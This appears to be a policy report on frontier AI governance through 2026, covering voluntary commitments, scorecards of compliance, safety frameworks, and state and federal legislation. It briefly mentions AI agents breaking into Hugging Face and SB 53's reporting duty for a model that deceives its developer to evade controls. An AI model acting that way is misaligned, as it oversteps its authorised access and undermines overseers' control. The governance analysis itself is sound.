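On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement in which engineers and researchers from rival firms addressed the government directly. Most earlier engagement with the government had gone through chief executives and policy staff.

The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement's website, Pacing the Frontier (2026), listed 1,171 a day later, and Willison found 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

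The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might push progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of automated AI development.

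The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that those he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted the option of one later, with a third party's support. If five companies agreed to stop training models above a certain size for three months, the tools the signatories had in mind would have to show each company that the other four had stopped. The tools might do this by measuring the electricity used by data centres or by inspecting records from the chips. No such system exists for the whole industry, and governments would need years of technical work and negotiation to build one that also covered China.

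Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the premise of the tech employees' statement, but neither company promised anything. In posts quoted by CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, Anthropic agreed that the world needs tools to pace development and pointed to its own research. OpenAI was vaguer, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort.

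A sceptic could say that the companies lost nothing by this, since they could keep training larger models while waiting for Washington to design mechanisms for slowing development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have seen the problem. He wrote next to his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also called on the companies to negotiate together a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify.

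The statement helped make the subject respectable. Amodei's September essay took up the same idea, and Altman and Musk publicly supported it. But it would be hard to show that the staff caused this, since Amodei had signed their statement himself and the summer's break-ins had caused widespread alarm. The request to the US government has been less successful. The accord that Trump signed two months later covers audits and internal controls but has no mechanism for slowing development.

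### The Call for Control

Other governments made their own demands on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* counts 22 political leaders who endorsed it. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* names the countries:

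- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, together with the president of the European Commission
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Finland and Norway bring the total to 20 countries and the Commission, one short of the Hindustan Times figure. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but Kazakhstan and the Gulf states are also Asian participants.

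The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call at its launch. It stayed open to others, but Britain seems not to have joined in the following weeks. In a joint statement in October, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the British and Canadian governments mentioned that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed the Call, but did not mention a British signature. Neither government has explained this. Timing may be one reason, since Andy Burnham wanted to act as an "honest broker" and signing a text that Trump was bound to dislike would not have helped while his ministers were trying, that same month, to keep UK AISI's access to American models.

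The press reports list no company among the endorsers either, as expected for a declaration by political leaders. Two days after the launch, the heads of several AI companies came to the UN and asked for regulation. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The companies shared some concerns with the Call's signatories, but their leaders' appearance did not commit any company to the Call's demands.

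The leaders ask developers for transparent safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and want evaluators to have enough access to do the work properly. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region gain expertise. They also want UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

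The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for binding measures. The Call is not binding, and it asks companies for mandatory testing, which they can't impose on their rivals. The governments that signed could require testing within their own jurisdictions. Germany, for example, could pass a law requiring tests of any model sold there, and the European Commission has more market power than any single country on the list. But without the US and China, the proposed institution would have no authority over the governments of the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based.

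### Who gets a seat

The White House lunch in September 2026 had a narrower range of participants than either of the large 2023 meetings. The table counts the people or organisations named on published lists or, for the lunch, in press reports. The Bletchley figures are approximate because some organisations fit more than one heading.

| Meeting or body | Companies | Academics and civil society | Unions |
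|---|---|---|---|
| First Insight Forum, September 2023 | About half of 22 guests | Several, including the heads of two civil rights groups | 3 presidents |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 40 companies and industry groups | About 45 institutions | None |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 | 13 of 22 members | 6 | None |
| White House lunch, September 2026 | 7 companies | None named | None named |

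These numbers do not measure influence. At Bletchley, universities and civil society groups slightly outnumbered companies on the first day, but Sunak and the other leaders discussed testing with a much smaller group on the second day. The lunch also had a different purpose from the other meetings. It is reasonable for a government to start with the companies when it wants them to sign a promise about their own boards and auditors.

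Before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised it in an open letter to Sunak, organised by the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions), the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI and paid too much attention to remote dangers. They argued that people were already losing jobs, loans and benefits because of decisions made with AI, and that small companies had been shut out as well.

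The organisers replied that about 100 participants could have a focused discussion about frontier models, while a larger meeting would end in prepared speeches. They had also held earlier events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Wanting a focused discussion is a good reason for a small meeting but a weak one for leaving out unions, since one more participant would not have spoiled it. The complaint was also a little too broad, because the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now were both invited, and neither is friendly to the industry.

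Who is invited affects which risks get attention. An engineer is likely to ask whether a model can write malicious code, while a union official will ask who checks the software that decides shifts and dismissals. Both governments can justify inviting mainly technical specialists because they have concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons since 2025. That reasoning is partly circular, since meetings dominated by developers and security officials helped set those priorities.

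### What did wider participation change?

Documents that someone outside the companies demonstrably changed are hard to find. The best candidate is NIST's guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 people and organisations, and issued a revised draft in January 2025. The revised draft covered open-weight models in more detail, as well as how to judge the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it, and added advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks.

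Academics and open-source advocates had asked for changes like these, but companies that release open models had an obvious interest in them too. The revision is therefore evidence that public comment can change a text, but not that outsiders could have changed it against the industry's wishes.

It is also unclear which outside groups influenced NIST's 2026 work on AI agents. In February, NIST published a concept paper on giving agents secure digital identities, so that an organisation can tell which agent did what, and on whose authority. The paper drew more than 600 responses, which "directly shaped" the ten principles NIST issued in October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The article does not say who sent the responses or what NIST changed as a result. More than 400 people, some from civil society, took part in the workshop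 on AI incidents that preceded the October guidance, but attendance alone is weak evidence of who persuaded the drafters.

A better test is now under way. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published a draft on how to measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Companies have a stake in the method because a stricter one could show that their models are more dangerous than they have reported. If NIST publishes the comments with the commenters' names and explains which ones it accepted, anyone will be able to compare the draft with the final version and see whose objections led to changes.

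## Have companies kept their promises?

This is hard to judge, because many of the promises are vague and outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish. Adobe, which signed the White House commitments in September 2023, attacks its own image generator to find weaknesses but does not make clear which risks it tests for. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave it no credit for internal testing. A low score can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it.

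Vague wording can also raise a company's score. The companies promised to protect children, but the promise did not specify how much protection was enough, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got credit for working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers knew that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

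### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence in documents that each company published by the end of 2024. They did not count leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements, which arose partly because the commitments were ambiguous.

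Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how the method works. This commitment has three indicators:

- **Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment?** Yes. Anthropic had described security measures designed to protect them, including controls that require two people.
- **Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?** Yes. Anthropic's safety framework indicated that it had one.
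- **Does it limit access to staff who need it?** No credit. The framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that Anthropic restricted access to the weights.

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. It may well have restricted access to the weights, in which case it lost the point for not saying so.

Each indicator counts equally towards a company's total. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

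| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Report on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but fewer published safety tests |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with the government |
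| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered all the listed risks |
| Apply AI to social problems | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward people who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The watermark score is too high. Anthropic received all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models. Without the watermarking category, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84% on watermarking, so this is probably the commitment that companies kept best.

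The study gives two averages for model weights because it scores Palantir zero in one place and gives it full marks in another. Protecting weights ranks last on either average. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can confirm that a protection exists without explaining how to get around it.

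Some companies judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty scheme without saying that it covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it no credit because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Their reading is more sensible because the companies had separately promised public reports.

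The study cannot show how well a company did what it promised, because a company that spent two days attacking its model could get the same point as one that spent two months. The scores also don't cover models released after 2024. The researchers didn't test whether any company would have behaved differently without the commitments. They recommended that companies publish a report six months after signing such commitments, partly so that outsiders could find out what had changed.

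### Who published a safety framework?

The promise that companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check than a promise to protect model weights, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and METR, the research group that examined the Hugging Face attack, has kept a list of the companies that met it.

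A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not yet published a policy. By December, Nvidia was no longer on that list, and the number of signatories to the Seoul commitments had grown from 16 to 20.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published late, by December 2025 | Nvidia |
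| Published something different | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 companies, including IBM and Samsung, as having failed to keep their promise. That seems right for IBM, because METR notes that IBM's summary is not a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung has a slightly better case, but the Seoul commitments covered each company's most capable models, which rarely run on phones.

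None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had Mistral, which is French, or Inflection, which is American. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, which makes these the clearest broken promises of the period.

### Do the frameworks meet the Seoul text?

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 published frameworks. All 12 include safeguards for releasing models and some form of accountability, but several lack things that the companies had promised in Seoul:

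- Three of them (Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) do not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.
- Three (Cohere, Magic and Nvidia) do not describe when the company would halt a release.
- Four (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) do not describe when it would halt development.

In Seoul, all signatories promised "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Only six companies covered both halting development and halting deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company could argue that "or" lets it choose one, but if it stopped only the release, it could keep training a model it knows is too dangerous.

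METR recorded only whether each element was present and did not judge its quality. Several of the thresholds are loose. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. The comparison with 2021 gives testers a fixed baseline, but they must still decide what "meaningful" means. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility. xAI relies more on numbers than most, but its framework describes them as thresholds that the company "may utilize". The signatories had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but few of these examples are precise enough to settle a disagreement about that.

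In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risk, graded the same number of frameworks on 65 criteria. They drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, which the researchers accept may be natural in a field much younger than those industries. The Seoul commitments also did not require companies to match the standards of a nuclear plant, so the low scores do not prove that anyone broke a promise. A more worrying finding is that the frameworks' wording is often too vague to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

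### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade.

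| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul? | Framework by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
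| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for judging promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks METR had credited with both kinds of halt. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

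The institute also looked at what companies tell governments and each other. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared the kinds of information their agreement covers, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

The index is a poor measure of compliance because many of its indicators cover things companies never promised governments they would do. These include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

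The grades also depend heavily on who gives them. The institute sets no fixed weights within an area and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. Some reviewers hold strong public views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the results. He may be right, but a panel with more sympathetic members might have given higher grades. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its fall from C+ to C since the previous edition deserves little weight.

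The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' reports and has to assume they are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The institute and SaferAI agree that the frameworks are weak, but they did not reach this view independently, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

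### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free, but Google did not publish a safety report with it. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of the promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The activist group PauseAI published their open letter, and the number of parliamentarians listed in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI, 2025) later rose to 63. One of them, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional. In the letter, the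 parliamentarians also objected that when Google did publish details of its safety testing, it mentioned outside testers without saying whether UK AISI was one of them.

According to a timeline from PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a report because the March version was an "experimental" release.

This is a weak defence. Calling a model experimental may warn users that it makes mistakes, but a criminal could use the free version as easily as a finished one. If companies could avoid reporting by choosing a label, the promise to report would mean very little. Google's better defence is that neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a report on a new model. Google acted against the purpose of its promises, but it is harder to show that it broke their exact words.

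Google was also far from the worst company at public reporting. It met six of the seven public reporting indicators in Wang and colleagues' study, whose evidence ended three months before this release. Its good record on an earlier model evidently did not ensure a prompt report on this one.

The British government put little public pressure on Google. In July an MP had asked for its assessment of whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers. Since UK AISI depends on Google's goodwill, ministers had a reason to prefer private discussions to public criticism.

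### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in this version the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability.

Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version replaces binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The company now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

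Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) also reported that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which had not emerged. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

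This argument has some force, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and loses some influence over how the industry handles the next dangerous model. But the Seoul commitments were supposed to help with this problem, since Anthropic's main rivals had made the same promise in the same week. If each company now makes its restraint depend on the others, each can cite the others as a reason to continue. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

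It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The signatories may change their approach if they do so openly and give reasons, and Anthropic published its new policy with an explanation. But their promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic would clearly break it by releasing such a model because a rival had done so. Changing the policy made that easier but did not itself put a dangerous model on the market.

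Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added some obligations, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. The Future of Life Institute's panel still gave this framework its highest grade, although one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both views are reasonable, because risk reports give outsiders more to examine in ordinary times, but the old pledge mattered most in an emergency, when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

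Companies can also revise these documents quickly. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. Frequent updates help a company respond to new evidence, but anyone checking its conduct must first work out which version applied at the time.

### Did the promises change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise without changing anything if it promised what it already did or planned to do. To find out whether the promises made a difference, researchers would need to estimate what companies would have done without them.

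One way to estimate a promise's effect is to compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not, before and after the signing. Suppose that signatories published safety reports for 40% of their new models in the year before they signed and 70% in the year after, while the share among the non-signatories rose from 30% to 55%. The promise might then explain only five percentage points of the signatories' 30-point increase. The rest would have some other cause, such as pressure from customers.

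This comparison is difficult because nearly all the leading Western developers signed. Wang and colleagues compared early signatories with later ones, but had no group of non-signatories. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two extra months probably doesn't explain so large a gap. A more likely explanation, which the researchers suggest, is that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The White House had first approached the companies with the most advanced models and the largest safety teams.

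In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signatories had published a framework by June 2026, and neither of the two non-signatories had. But those two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and the Chinese companies that did sign had not published frameworks either. The difference may therefore have more to do with where companies are based than with whether they signed.

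The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that the deadline had an effect. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks in September 2024. By March 2025, just after the Paris deadline, METR's list implies that 11 of the Seoul signatories had published one. The new publishers included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and G42, which are very different businesses. So many companies probably would not have finished this work within a few months of one another without a shared deadline.

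The Seoul commitments therefore probably led several companies to write safety frameworks, or at least to publish them sooner. The commitments can't explain every framework, because Anthropic had its policy eight months before Seoul. Legal deadlines in the US and Europe may have prompted later improvements, since the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as those deadlines approached.

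Publishing a framework is also a much smaller change than delaying a profitable model. The best evidence of a deeper effect would be company records showing that a company wanted to release a model, found that it had crossed a published threshold, and held it back for that reason. Employees or a government institute that had seen the test results could confirm such a case. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company may credit its principles for a delay it needed anyway.

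Companies can also show restraint without having promised it. Anthropic announced its six-week development delay in November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. If the pledge had still been in place, many people would have credited it for the delay.

The White House accord, whose first deadlines fall at the end of December, allows a cleaner test because Microsoft did not sign it and can serve as a comparison. If researchers record now which companies already have an outside auditor for their safety controls, they can later compare the six signatories with Microsoft and with the signatories' own earlier practice. One company is a very small comparison group, but the White House commitments of 2023 had no comparison group at all.

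## Has engagement led to law or replaced it?

Voluntary promises might lead to law if companies try out a practice, officials see how well it works, and a legislature then makes it compulsory. The Biden administration described its 2023 commitments in roughly this way. But promises might also replace law, because a government that can point to a signed commitment has less reason to spend years passing a statute.

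If companies' promises are a draft for legislation, we would expect laws to follow within a few years and reuse their ideas. We would also expect companies that already keep the promises to mostly support these laws, since they would have to change little. If the promises are a substitute for legislation, we would expect officials to cite them as a reason not to legislate, and companies to offer them when a bill looks likely. Both accounts could be partly true, since a legislature might copy the promises into law and leave out everything the companies had not already accepted.

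### What California made compulsory

California's legislature first passed a bill, SB 1047, that was much stricter than anything companies had promised. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on the operators of computing clusters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report on what to do instead.

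State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based his next bill, SB 53, on that report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models.

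California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the legislators' reasoning. They found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. These findings match the draft hypothesis almost exactly.

Most of the duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order.

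| Duty under SB 53 | Earlier promise | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | The company must follow it, review it yearly and give reasons for important changes |
| Publish a report on each new model | White House, 2023 | The report is due by the day of release |
| Explain how it protects model weights | White House, 2023 | The explanation must be in the published framework |
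| Explain how it uses outside assessors | White House, 2023, and Seoul, 2024 | The company must say how far they were involved, but need not hire any |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | A general promise in 2023 to share information about dangers | A deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | No specific promise | Normally every three months, in confidence |
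| Protect staff who report serious dangers | No specific promise | A ban on retaliation and an anonymous way to report |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No specific promise | A civil penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |

The first four duties mostly add deadlines and penalties to promises companies had already made, and the last three are new. The deadline for model reports would have mattered in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report and called the release experimental. SB 53 exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate a model, which leaves some room for the same excuse, but a free release to the general public would be hard to fit into the exemption.

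The duty to follow a framework is also limited, because the company writes the framework and can change it. Suppose a company has promised two weeks of outside testing before each release. If it launches a model after three days of testing, it breaks the law. But it could change the promise to three days on 1 March, launch on 10 March, and publish the new version with its reasons by 31 March. SB 53 would also allow a change such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, as long as the company explained it.

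The duty to report incidents probably did not cover most of the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

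### How opponents narrowed the bill

The reporting duty was once broader. An official analysis written just before the final votes, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also:

- dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
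- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

Anthropic supported the bill, along with civil society groups, unions and AI safety organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless legislators amended it, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

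An OpenAI proposal fits the substitute hypothesis well. In August 2025 the company wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with the US testing centre. California did not adopt the idea in that form. The bill lets a state office recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, which is a stricter requirement than a private agreement.

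### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the act when she signed it, while also asking for a federal law. Illinois had approved its own bill, SB 315, by June 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with the Seoul commitments and several other texts.

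| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |

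CSIS concludes that the strictest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act included outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but the final text has neither. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the evaluation requirement. None of the newer state bills it examined contains the full-shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

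That supports the draft hypothesis, but it also suggests that existing practice often sets an upper limit on the law. Illinois is the main exception. Its legislators required outside audits before six companies promised to hire external auditors in the White House accord of September 2026. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, passed in autumn 2026, go further by creating a process for validating AI auditors, which companies had not promised in 2023 or 2024.

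Shared advisers may also explain why the laws resemble the promises. CSIS points out that the same few companies, academics and campaign groups advised on nearly all of these texts between 2023 and 2025. They might have pressed for state laws to require published safety frameworks even if no company had signed anything in Seoul. But California's legislators cited the voluntary frameworks directly, so the earlier practice influenced the law in at least that state.

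It is less clear how many companies these laws cover. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, exceeded 10^26 operations. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely disclose their computing use and SB 53 also counts the computing they use to modify a model after its first training run.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

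In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill. Trump then turned to measures that did not need Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

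In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported a week later that Republicans disagreed about how AI affected children and voters, and that nobody had a clear plan for passing a law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override conflicting state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws this way.

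The administration has had some success against state AI legislation without a new federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the administration wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a broader AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

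Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads the tech trade group CCIA, points to states that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. His group's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because a company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet the usual deadline in all three states with frontier laws.

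### Why Congress has not passed a law

The bill closest to a compromise, the FRONTIER Act, began as a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers objected. In July the two introduced the narrower bill, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

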